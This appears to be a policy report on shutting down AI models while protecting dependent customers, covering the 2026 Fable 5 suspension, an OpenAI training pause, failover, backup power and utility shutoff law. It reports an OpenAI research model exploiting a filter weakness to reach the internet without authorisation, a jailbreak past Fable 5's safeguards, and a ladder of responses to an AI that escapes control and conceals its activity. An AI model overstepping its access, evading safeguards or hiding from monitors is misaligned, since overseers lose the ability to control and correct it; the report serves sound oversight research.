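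Anthropic's claim about other models is its best argument because it can be tested. The company later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, but it ran those tests itself and had its most valuable product at stake. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, Lutnick's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that his order implied were inadequate.

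The government argued that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using a model with Mythos's hacking ability, and outsiders had bypassed one of them within three days. It was reasonable to worry that a worse jailbreak might follow. But the government never published its evidence, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

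### What customers lost and what they used instead

The clearest losses were in security work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. Many signatories worked for companies with a commercial interest in getting the models back.

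Some of the organisations affected run essential services. Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations since April, and the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the first users included banks and communications companies. But Reuters, Axios, Fortune and Bloomberg Government did not report any interruption at a hospital, bank, power company or telephone network. These organisations probably used Mythos to examine their systems rather than to run them. A bank can keep operating without searching for flaws, although it may suffer later if an attacker finds one first.

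The lack of reported outages is weak evidence that there were none, because a company that lost an internal tool for a day would have little reason to announce it. But an outage at a hospital or a grid company would probably have reached the press, because reporters were following the dispute closely.

Customers had almost no notice. Anthropic's statement was public at least 58 minutes before Willison lost access, but anyone who wasn't reading the news on a Friday night would have learned of the withdrawal from an error message. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot lost Fable 5 at the same time, and that running sessions failed while new requests moved to Opus 4.8. The site summarises other outlets' reporting, so these details are less certain than Willison's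 log.

Willison received a 404 error with a message to use Opus 4.8. The large cloud hosts do not count 404 errors as downtime, so a customer with an uptime guarantee on the same terms could have lost the model for weeks while the supplier recorded no downtime.

Some customers switched models easily. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a post by Cosmic, which sells website-management software with AI agents, says that the company's agents moved automatically to Opus 4.8 and stayed there after Fable returned unless customers changed the setting. A failed run skips one cycle, and the customer's website keeps working. This use of AI is fairly undemanding, and Cosmic has an interest in making the switch sound smooth.

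Other customers had more to check before switching models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to confirm that a substitute model met their customer commitments, validation procedures and any rules for their sector. A hospital that had validated one model for reading scans could not rely on an error message's recommendation to use another. Opus 4.8 was available within seconds, but such a customer might have needed weeks to validate it.

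### How access came back

Access was restored in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic said in a statement quoted by DW that these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

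The government therefore gave priority to essential services, but not until two weeks after the shutdown, and only in the United States. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, and the first stage did not help them.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform got it back soon afterwards. The public had been without the model for about 18 days.

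In return, Anthropic agreed to let government partners test its most advanced models before release, quickly share information about jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and some users complained that the restored model was worse than the one they had lost.

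The new classifier dealt with the technique that Amazon had reported, but Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. The government had no general test for deciding when the model was safe again, and Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. Customers could not have predicted when access would return, because that depended on a private negotiation.

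### How much the suspension proves

The case is strong evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model worldwide within hours. Anthropic did so on a Friday evening, without preparation and although it disagreed with the order.

There is good evidence that older models can handle the demand when a newer one becomes unavailable, but it comes from an easy test. Most of Fable's users had been working with an older model four days earlier, so their software still supported it and Anthropic still had the computers to run it. Even in August, Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8, according to data on 70,000 businesses from the payments company Ramp, reported by Gizmodo. A developer that had retired its older model, or reassigned the chips that ran it, could not have moved everyone back overnight.

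The case provides very little evidence about what happens when companies lose an AI service they deeply depend on. The research firm Gartner judged that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Few companies could have rewritten their procedures around it in that time, let alone dismissed the staff who had previously done the work.

The northern electricity company, which has used its model for eighteen months, would have had a much harder weekend if an order like Lutnick's had reached the model's developer at the same hour on the Friday before the gale. The model would have stopped at about three on Saturday morning, possibly partway through a sequence of load transfers. Because the company is British, the order would have been aimed at users like it. The first stage of restoration covered only American organisations, so the company would have waited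 until more than two weeks after the storm to regain access.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a weakness in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot, which its task did not authorise. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen.

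IANS (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* that OpenAI then paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Tool-based use means letting a model act on other software, such as a web browser. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

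Later accounts indicate that the pause did not reach customers, although on that description it could have, since many of them use models with tools. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that on 1 October OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. Exame adds that the company's changes affected research environments, which are separate from those that serve customers. None of these reports mentions a customer who lost service.

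OpenAI could therefore stop training for 11 days without giving notice, providing a fallback or paying compensation. It announced the restart only on 23 October, and nobody outside the company needed to know sooner. The pause delayed OpenAI's own research, and the company alone decided when to resume. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier that year. OpenAI said it had since patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

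Nobody outside a company can object when it stops an internal run, but the stop can still be slow. OpenAI took more than half as long to stop one unauthorised run, which no customer depended on, as Anthropic took to cut off Willison after the directive arrived. OpenAI's delay came from a failed mechanism and confusion among staff, and changing continuity duties would fix neither.

The comparison suggests that a developer should look for dangerous behaviour before release, when stopping a model harms other people least. Anthropic's agreement to give the government earlier access to its models is consistent with that reasoning. But Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had already tested Fable 5 for weeks, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past its safeguards that worried officials enough to stop the model.

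## Backups and failover: when resilience makes a system harder to stop

OpenAI's unauthorised run in September kept going because an automatic stop failed. Working backups can make a commercial AI service just as hard to stop. Engineers assume that any part of an online service will eventually fail, so they arrange for something else to take over without waiting for a person to decide. This practice, called high availability, is how a company meets a continuity duty or an uptime promise, but it also hinders anyone who wants to halt the service and controls only part of it.

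### Copies, rerouting and automatic restarts

A provider usually runs several copies of a model, often in different regions. Suppose each of two regions works 99.5% of the time and either could carry all the traffic. One region alone would be down for 216 minutes in a 30-day month. If the two fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or about one minute a month.

Failover software sends each copy of a model a test request every few seconds, directs customers away from any copy that doesn't answer, and often starts a replacement. It does this whether the copy crashed or someone turned it off on purpose. If a regulator ordered the servers in one building switched off, the same model could be answering the same customers from another country a minute later.

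A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, a financial technology trade article, describes how backups can make AI harder to stop at banks and trading firms, which need those backups to stay available. Shutting a British data centre might slow one of their applications without stopping it, and tasks already in a queue might still run.

Backups and failover make a system harder to stop for a data-centre owner or a national government, because each can reach only some of the copies. They don't hinder a developer that controls every copy, as Anthropic did in June.

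### When a data centre loses the grid

On at least three occasions since July 2024, data centres in Virginia have switched from the grid to backup power, similar to the two events that Colgan and colleagues cite. The records show how the equipment works.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how, on 10 July 2024, a failed component on a high-voltage line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Some data centres protect their computers from such dips with batteries that take over instantly and last long enough to start a generator. Others use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

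Some data centres also have equipment that counts voltage dips on the grid. After three dips within a minute, it typically switches the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. This is mostly what happened in July 2024, when data centres using about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid and about 1,260 megawatts of that demand did not return for hours.

Blunt and Hiller (2026) reported in *A New Threat to Power Grids* that roughly 40 data centres switched to their own power in February 2025. The largest episode came on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a line failed at 7:56 a.m. and data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to their own power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another group to disconnect. PJM lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand in all and needed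 nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

A deliberate cut to the grid connection would trigger the same equipment, and the computers would keep running for as long as the generators had fuel. The cut would also disturb the grid, but if it affected only one site the disturbance would probably be manageable, since the grid absorbed the much larger losses in Virginia without serious harm.

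These episodes are indirect evidence about deliberate shutdowns, because nobody was trying to stop the computers. An operator that wanted to obey a shutdown order could turn off its generators too. Backup power prevents a shutdown by grid cut only when the operator refuses to comply, can't be reached or has lost control of its building.

A shutdown could have to contend with a lot of backup power. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said data centres and other large users have 35 gigawatts of backup generators, according to Fortune (2026). Since January, he has allowed grid operators to order large users onto those generators when electricity is short. PJM had asked for this authority several times but had not used it by July, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

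Some new data centers will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would generate most of their own electricity. One small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and ran on diesel.

### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues set out a series of escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control, the last of which is cutting the power.

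| Step | Who acts | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or operator | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials, voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | It has access that nobody has a record of |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control |
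| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many private companies must all act, under legal powers that are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers in another country |

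The later steps are blunter, and most need more people's agreement. Finding the right building is also difficult. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

Colgan and colleagues consider a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, modifies it and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The developer has a contract with the firm but cannot switch the model off, so step 3 is unavailable. They think a power cut is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. It is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone issues an order.

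They also argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. That seems right about most of the bills. One exception is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both US parties introduced in September. ITPro reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents.

The ladder is less relevant to an ordinary hosted model. On Thursday night, the northern electricity company's developer could carry out steps 2 and 3 in minutes, because it runs every copy. It holds back because of the gale on Saturday, and none of the six steps provides for the people who depend on the system.

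### Removing the model and keeping the service

The electricity company needs a service that takes in fault reports, ranks them and sends out crews, but any suitable model could do the ranking. An engineer can put a gateway between the company's software and the models. The gateway is a program that chooses which model or older program answers each request. Withdrawing a model then means changing one entry in the gateway, and the next request goes to the fallback.

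Restart software will bring a model back unless it has a record that the model was stopped deliberately. One solution is a shared list of stopped versions that every region checks before it runs a copy. But a region may lose access to the list. If it keeps running its copies, a network fault could leave a dangerous model running. If it halts them, a fault in the list could take down the service everywhere, which is the kind of failure high availability is meant to prevent.

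Permission that expires is a reasonable compromise. Suppose each region's permission to run a model lasts 15 minutes and the region renews it every minute. Once someone puts the model on the list, every copy stops within 15 minutes, even if the network is down. If the list itself fails for less than 14 minutes, no customer notices. A hospital might want permission to last longer and a cautious developer might want it to expire sooner, and they can negotiate the length.

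Agents need finer controls because their earlier instructions can remain in effect after a halt. A-Team Insight recommends that firms be able to freeze task queues, cancel credentials and block individual tools. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can cut off one agent's access without affecting the others.

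All of this depends on the firm knowing which systems use which model. A firm that doesn't know this may have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and shutting down infrastructure that many unrelated services share.

### Restricting a model in stages

A developer can also limit a model without removing it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts a developer's options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Much of the list came from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and it applies only to models that the developer hosts or otherwise controls.

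The electricity company's developer would have four main choices:

- It could throttle the model by capping the number of load transfers it makes in an hour. This limits how fast harm can build up, but the model could still disguise the transfers that remain.
- It could disable transfers and leave the model to rank faults, with engineers making every transfer themselves. That removes the function the model abused, although the engineers would have to watch for odd rankings.
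- It could revert to an earlier version, which helps only if that version doesn't do the same thing.
- It could halt the model, which is the surest way to stop it and does the most harm to the repair work.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild restrictions and a high one for a shutdown, because false alarms are costly. They also noted that delay would make shutdowns harder. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many businesses relied on either. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when it went offline.

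Developers and legislators have since taken up parts of the scheme. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the five groups, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require US officials to consider a similar series of graduated measures. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is a capability restriction that blocks one kind of request and passes it to Opus 4.8. Suppliers' suspension clauses come close to another recommendation, that contracts should permit these restrictions.

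Automatic shutdown has made less progress. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had overhauled its response system and wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Ten days later, the automatic stop that OpenAI's staff expected did not happen.

Developers have paid the least attention to dependent customers. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to require fallback plans for safety-critical users, and wanted the developer to contact those users first. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the developer restricts access for everyone except customers on a list prepared in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. In June, by contrast, power companies and hobbyists alike would have learned from the news or an error message that Fable 5 was gone.

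Another of their scenarios illustrates a serious weakness in keeping a list of exempt customers. A model starts giving unrelated answers to about 15% of requests, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, who keep receiving the bad answers until staff shut the model down completely. A hospital with an exemption keeps its access to the model but becomes one of the few customers still exposed to the fault.

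### How much work the fallback can do

When the electricity company falls back on its old scheduling program and six engineers, it clears storm faults at half the usual speed, and the wait for repairs much more than doubles.

Suppose the gale causes 12 faults an hour for ten hours, and each fault cuts off 300 customers. With the model, the company clears ten faults an hour. By the end of the gale, 20 of the 120 faults remain, and crews clear them two hours later. With the fallback, the company clears five an hour, so 70 faults remain when the wind drops, and the last customers wait another 14 hours.

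The table adds two other cases. In one, the developer has disabled load transfers but the model still ranks faults, and the company clears eight faults an hour. In the other, the six engineers split into two shifts of three, and the rate falls to two and a half an hour. The average wait is the time a fault spends in the queue.

| Arrangement | Faults cleared per hour | Hours from start of gale to last repair | Average wait | Customer-hours without power |
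|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works normally | 10 | 12 | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| Model ranks faults, engineers make transfers | 8 | 15 | 2.5 hours | 90,000 |
| Old program, six engineers throughout | 5 | 24 | 7 hours | 252,000 |
| Old program, three engineers at a time | 2.5 | 48 | 19 hours | 684,000 |

Halving the speed makes the average wait seven times as long, because every new fault joins a longer queue. The partial restriction is far less disruptive, which is a strong reason to build that option before an emergency.

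The last row is probably the most realistic fallback case, because six people can't work for 24 hours without a break, and these six will have spent most of Friday checking half-finished load transfers. Keeping six on duty around the clock would take 12 engineers on 12-hour shifts. Matching the model would take 24 if the rate rises in proportion to the number of engineers, but the old program or the number of repair crews could limit the rate instead.

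A working fallback must therefore have passed a test at the volume of work it would face in a crisis, and the company must employ enough people who still know how to use it. The engineers in this example may have forgotten how after eighteen months. For some uses, no fallback may be good enough. O'Brien and colleagues note that limiting AI's role from the start can be safer, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

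### When the fallback has the same fault

The estimate of one minute of downtime a month with two regions assumes that the regions fail independently. A power cut in one region does not affect the other, but if both run the same model, any flaw in the model is present in both. An earlier version of the model may share the flaw, because developers usually train successive versions on similar data with similar methods.

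The June shutdown may be an example. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order removed one model, but anyone using the others could still reproduce it.

In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about unrelated answers, staff discover that the model itself caused the trouble by taking computing power from its other copies. They withdraw it and refuse to replace it with any earlier model until they know whether earlier models could do the same. In a different scenario, after an attack defeats one company's safeguards, government and industry meet to consider whether rival models also need to be withdrawn.

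A rival's model is probably a better backup than an earlier version, but it isn't fully independent, because the fault may come from outside the model. If the electricity company's instructions reward quick balancing and limit the size of each transfer, any capable model might learn to split large transfers into small ones. In that case, switching suppliers wouldn't fix the fault.

A short test of an earlier version on the company's records would prove little. Suppose the current model had 2,000 opportunities to split a transfer over the eighteen months and did so 11 times, a rate of 0.55%. An earlier version with the same fault rate would have a 58% chance of handling 100 cases without a split. The company would need to test about 540 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. Software could replay that many records before Saturday, but they may not reflect conditions in a gale.

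If every safety stop also suspended earlier versions of the model and similar competing models, a hospital with two AI suppliers could lose both on the same night. The old scheduling program seems a better backup in that case, since it contains no model and can't share a model's tendencies. But if it runs on servers next to the model, an order to shut down the data centre would stop both.

### Evidence from drills and surveys

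Backup power has had at least three large, unplanned tests in Virginia, but there seems to have been no comparable test of working without AI. No hospital, power company or regulator appears to have published results from a drill in 2025 or 2026 in which staff worked without an AI system they normally used.

Kiteworks asked companies whether they could stop an agent, not whether they could manage without it. Kelly reports a survey by the technology company Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. That shows concern among businesses in Britain and Europe, where some fear a cut-off by the US government, but it doesn't show how well they would cope. Proton also sells alternatives to American services.

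Regulators have begun to look at dependence on AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a report on an audit of New York utilities' use of AI, which cited a risk in "growing dependency". Small companies may be the most exposed. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to invest in many models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few.

The electricity company could run a drill without risking anyone's supply. It could feed the fault reports from a past storm into a copy of its control system, disconnect the model without warning the engineers, and count the faults they cleared. The drill would have to last through a change of shift, since the figures are worst when only three people are on duty. It would also have to run at storm volume, because on a calm day with two faults an hour, even three engineers using the old program would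 keep up, and the company would conclude that its fallback worked.

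## Electricity: the duty to supply and deliberate power cuts

The electricity industry had to reconcile continuity of service with safety long before anyone used AI on a grid. California utilities cut off their own customers to prevent wildfires, and a regulator reviews how they did it. Conversely, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Department order a power plant to keep running even if it breaks pollution limits.

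### The duty to serve

An American electric utility usually has a monopoly over the local wires, so it cannot choose its customers. In *Allocating Electricity*, Klass and Owen describe the duty to serve everyone in a utility's territory as a founding premise of the country's electricity system. They quote the legal scholar Jim Rossi, who wrote in 1998 that utilities must extend service to customers in their territories and then continue it. A utility must also have enough capacity to meet peak demand without blackouts.

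AI developers have no comparable duty to supply. They can turn customers away, and the large suppliers' standard contracts let the supplier end the agreement on 30 days' notice. A utility has to justify cutting the power because its basic obligation is to supply it, whereas a developer usually has to explain withdrawing a model only if it promised to keep the model available.

Klass and Owen question whether the duty to serve should apply unchanged to data centres, which could use up new generating capacity as fast as utilities build it. They propose a system of contracts and trading based partly on the natural gas market, where some customers buy firm supply and others accept that the seller may interrupt theirs. Customers with interruptible contracts know the risk in advance and can prepare for it.

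### The legal basis for California's shutoffs

Section 451 of California's Public Utilities Code requires every utility to provide the "adequate, efficient, just, and reasonable" service needed to promote the public's safety, health, comfort and convenience. This duty to supply electricity is also the main legal basis for cutting it off. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, reads the reference to safety as authority to cut power when supplying it is dangerous. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting De-Energization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019) also relies on section 399.2, which requires utilities to run their grids safely.

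On this reading, the duty to supply and the power to cut do not conflict, because both come from an obligation to protect the public. The utility has to judge whether supplying or cutting power is safer at the time. A promise of 99.9% uptime leaves no room for that judgement without an exception, so whether a continuity duty needs an exception can depend on how lawmakers word it.

Electrical equipment has historically caused fewer than 10% of California's reported wildfires but about half of the most destructive ones. High winds can bring a live line down onto dry brush, and the same winds then spread the fire.

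The commission was nevertheless slow to accept planned shutoffs. Liu (2023) recounts in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, a California Supreme Court ruling, that San Diego Gas & Electric asked the commission to approve a shutoff programme in 2009. The commission agreed that utilities could cut power in an emergency but rejected the programme, and told the company to weigh the reduced fire risk against the burden on customers. It set conditions for that company's shutoffs in 2012 and extended them to the other private utilities only in 2018, after a disastrous fire season. In between, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison cut power to some lines without having to meet them.

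### What a utility must do before and after a cut

A shutoff must be a last resort. The utility must reasonably believe there is an imminent and significant risk that strong winds will bring its lines into contact with dry vegetation. It must also consider alternatives and conclude that the benefit of the cut outweighs the danger of leaving people without power. The commission has declined to treat any particular wind speed as decisive and leaves the decision to the utility, because only the utility knows the condition of its equipment well enough to decide in real time.

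The 2019 guidelines set a timetable for warnings, which utilities must follow whenever possible. Emergency services, local governments, and water and communications companies should get a warning 48 to 72 hours before the cut, and everyone else 24 to 48 hours before. All of them should get another warning one to four hours before the cut, if possible. The utility must also notify them when the cut begins, just before power returns and once it is back.

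Well before the fire season, each utility must list the critical facilities in its area, such as hospitals, police stations, water plants and mobile phone sites, and help them work out how long they could operate without electricity. It may have to provide generators to those that are badly prepared. In 2021 the commission extended the list to food banks, shelters and local election offices, according to RCRC, an association of rural Californian counties.

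Households that need electricity for medical equipment can register for a tariff called medical baseline. Utilities must keep these customers' contact details up to date, let them choose how to receive warnings, and tell emergency services how many of them live in an area that is about to lose power. The guidelines don't forbid utilities from cutting these customers' power, and a ban would be difficult to apply because one line can serve a home with a ventilator and a hundred other homes. The guidelines therefore protect these customers mostly by providing information, which helps only if they can use it.

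After a shutoff, the utility has 10 business days to send the commission a report. The report must explain any late warnings, summarise complaints and claims, and describe how the utility restored power. The utility must also report any case where it warned people of a shutoff that did not happen. The commission can then review whether the decision to shut off power was reasonable. In August 2026 the commission adopted a standard format for the three largest utilities to report on outages and the effects of their wildfire precautions, as described in RCRC's *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026).

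### The cuts of October 2019

Within months of these rules being adopted, PG&E cut power on a very large scale three times in just over three weeks, and many customers were without it for nearly a week. The figures below come from CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), in which an administrative law judge examined how the company carried out the cuts. Each customer account can represent a whole household or business.

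| Dates in 2019 | Accounts cut off | Accounts not warned | Medical customers not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 October | 729,000 | About 23,000 | About 500 |
| 23–25 October | 177,000 | About 1,900 | About 15 |
| 26 October–1 November | 941,000 | About 28,600 | About 700 |

California's three largest private utilities, including PG&E, together cut power to more than 2.1 million accounts in late 2019, according to Utility Dive.

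PG&E's warnings directed customers to its website for the latest information, but the site was unavailable or not working for much of the first power cut. Its online maps overstated the affected area by as much as 20%, and several local governments could not get the correct data from the portal PG&E had set up for them. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a party to the case, argued that the website's failure directly affected public safety, particularly in wildfire areas.

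PG&E warned the holders of about 97% of the accounts it cut off. Few of Anthropic's customers received a direct warning before Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, although the company had to obey the order at once.

### What the commission punished

The judge set a penalty of $106 million, nearly all of it for the 3% whom PG&E had not warned. He rounded the customer numbers and used a higher rate for the second and third cuts.

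| Failure | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, first cut | 22,000 customers at $600 | $13.2 million |
| No warning, later cuts | 28,000 customers at $3,000 | $84 million |
| Lost electricity sales to unwarned customers | Estimate by a consumer group | $985,000 |
| No warning to medical customers, first cut | 600 customers at $2,000 | $1.2 million |
| No warning to medical customers, later cuts | 520 customers at $10,000 | $5.2 million |
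| Website, maps and data portals | Mostly daily or per-incident penalties | $1.418 million |

The penalty rates rose fivefold because PG&E had learned from the first power cut that its contact lists were incomplete, yet it still failed to warn thousands of people two weeks later. PG&E objected that it had no contact details for more than 20,000 of the accounts, and that utilities should not have to pay for imperfect performance. This defence is fair for customers who ignored its requests for a phone number, but weaker for medical customers, whom the company already had on a special register.

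PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits under pressure from the governor, and the judge subtracted that sum from the $106 million penalty. The remaining $20 million was about 0.1% of the $18.2 billion that the company was authorised to collect in 2019. The commission's final decision in September 2021 kept the total at $106 million.

None of this money was a punishment for choosing to cut the power. The CPUC examined that choice separately in its *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021), which found that all three large utilities had failed in some respects to protect the public. PG&E did not identify the dangers of a blackout or weigh them against the danger of fire, the comparison that is supposed to justify a shutoff.

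The commission was reluctant to fine the utilities for this. It thought they had needed to make cuts in 2019, and it wanted them to make cuts more safely without becoming afraid to make any. It chose a milder remedy. The commission sets the total revenue that a Californian utility may collect, so a utility could recover sales lost in a blackout by charging customers more later. For future shutoffs, utilities would have to give up that money until they could show that they had improved.

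The consumer group estimated that an average customer's electricity costs $3.23 a day. At that rate, a repeat of the first October cut, with 729,000 accounts off for four days, would cost PG&E only about $9 million. An AI developer already loses its usage fees whenever it switches off a model, so no regulator has to impose that loss.

The commission has continued to seek penalties for poorly executed shutoffs. Axios' *California regulator to fine utilities $22M over power shutoffs* (2022) reported proposed penalties for the 2020 shutoffs of $12 million for PG&E, $10 million for Southern California Edison and $24,000 for San Diego Gas & Electric, which has the longest experience with planned shutoffs.

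### Why customers could not sue over the cuts

Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, brought a class action in 2019 on behalf of people who had lost power. He claimed $2.5 billion for spoiled food, lost business, dead phones, homes without running water and other losses. He argued that PG&E had made the cuts necessary by neglecting its grid for decades. He did not argue that PG&E had broken the commission's rules.

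California law lets customers sue a utility for breaking the law, but section 1759 of the Public Utilities Code bars most courts from interfering with the commission's work. A suit fails if the commission had authority over the subject, the commission had used that authority, and the suit would obstruct its policy. Nobody disputed the first two points, so the case depended on the third.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Gantner in November 2023. Liu explained that the commission wanted utilities to decide on shutoffs by comparing the dangers to the public of cutting the power and of leaving it on. A utility facing billions of dollars in damages might also consider its own liability, and perhaps leave the power on in a high wind. A jury would also have had to reconsider why the cuts happened and whether PG&E could have avoided them, which was the commission's job.

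Gantner replied that utilities would get a "free pass" for their negligence. The court answered that customers could complain to the commission, ask it to order changes and comment on each utility's yearly fire-prevention plan. But it accepted that the commission cannot award damages, so some people would never recover their losses, and said they should raise this with the legislature. It also accepted that liability might encourage PG&E to look after its grid, as Gantner argued.

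The ruling therefore removes one deterrent to bad maintenance to protect the decision to cut power. This is a reasonable exchange only if the commission supervises maintenance well. The commission's fine for the 2019 cuts was for bad communication rather than bad maintenance, and it was about 4% of what Gantner had claimed.

The protection is narrower than a general immunity. The court left open whether customers could sue if a utility broke the commission's rules during a shutoff, and whether a more limited suit over negligent maintenance could succeed. It also declined to decide the effect of PG&E's Rule 14, a term of service that, according to PG&E, excludes liability whenever a cut is necessary for public safety in the company's "sole opinion". Suspension clauses in AI contracts similarly leave the supplier to judge the danger.

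### Orders to keep a power plant running

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to generate in an emergency, even if its owner wants to shut it down or another law requires it to stop. Emergencies include a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity. The Secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing first. If the companies involved cannot agree on payment, federal regulators set the terms.

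At the Potomac River plant, a coal-fired station in Alexandria, Virginia, such an order conflicted with a safety rule. In August 2005 a computer study found that the plant's emissions were contributing to breaches of federal air-quality limits nearby. Virginia's environmental regulator told the owner, Mirant, to protect residents' health immediately, and Mirant shut down all five units on 24 August.

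Central Washington, just across the river, depended on the plant and two high-voltage lines. If the plant was off and both lines failed, government offices, hospitals and the city's sewage works would lose power, and the sewage works could then discharge untreated sewage into the Potomac. The District of Columbia's utility regulator asked for a federal order on the day the plant closed. The Energy Department issued one nearly four months later, on 20 December.

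The order required Mirant to generate as much power as the area needed whenever one of the lines was out of service. At other times, Mirant had to keep the units ready to start quickly and run them only as far as it could without contributing significantly to a breach of the air-quality limits. This limited the worst pollution for Alexandria's residents to times when a line outage had raised the risk of a blackout in Washington.

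The department extended the order several times and let it lapse in 2007, once the local utility had built new lines. The new lines, rather than the order, ended the conflict, because Washington no longer needed the plant to be ready at all hours.

### The protection Congress added in 2015

A federal order could require Mirant to generate electricity, but the law did not clearly excuse the company from the pollution limits it would break by obeying. Supporters of changing the law later told Congress that Virginia had fined Mirant for an air-quality breach that occurred while the order was in force.

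In December 2015 Congress amended section 202(c) as part of a transport funding law. If a company must break an environmental rule to obey an emergency order, the breach no longer counts as a violation, so the government cannot penalise the company and private citizens cannot sue it under that rule. The protection holds even if a court later overturns the order, so a plant owner can obey the Energy Secretary without first working out whether the order is valid.

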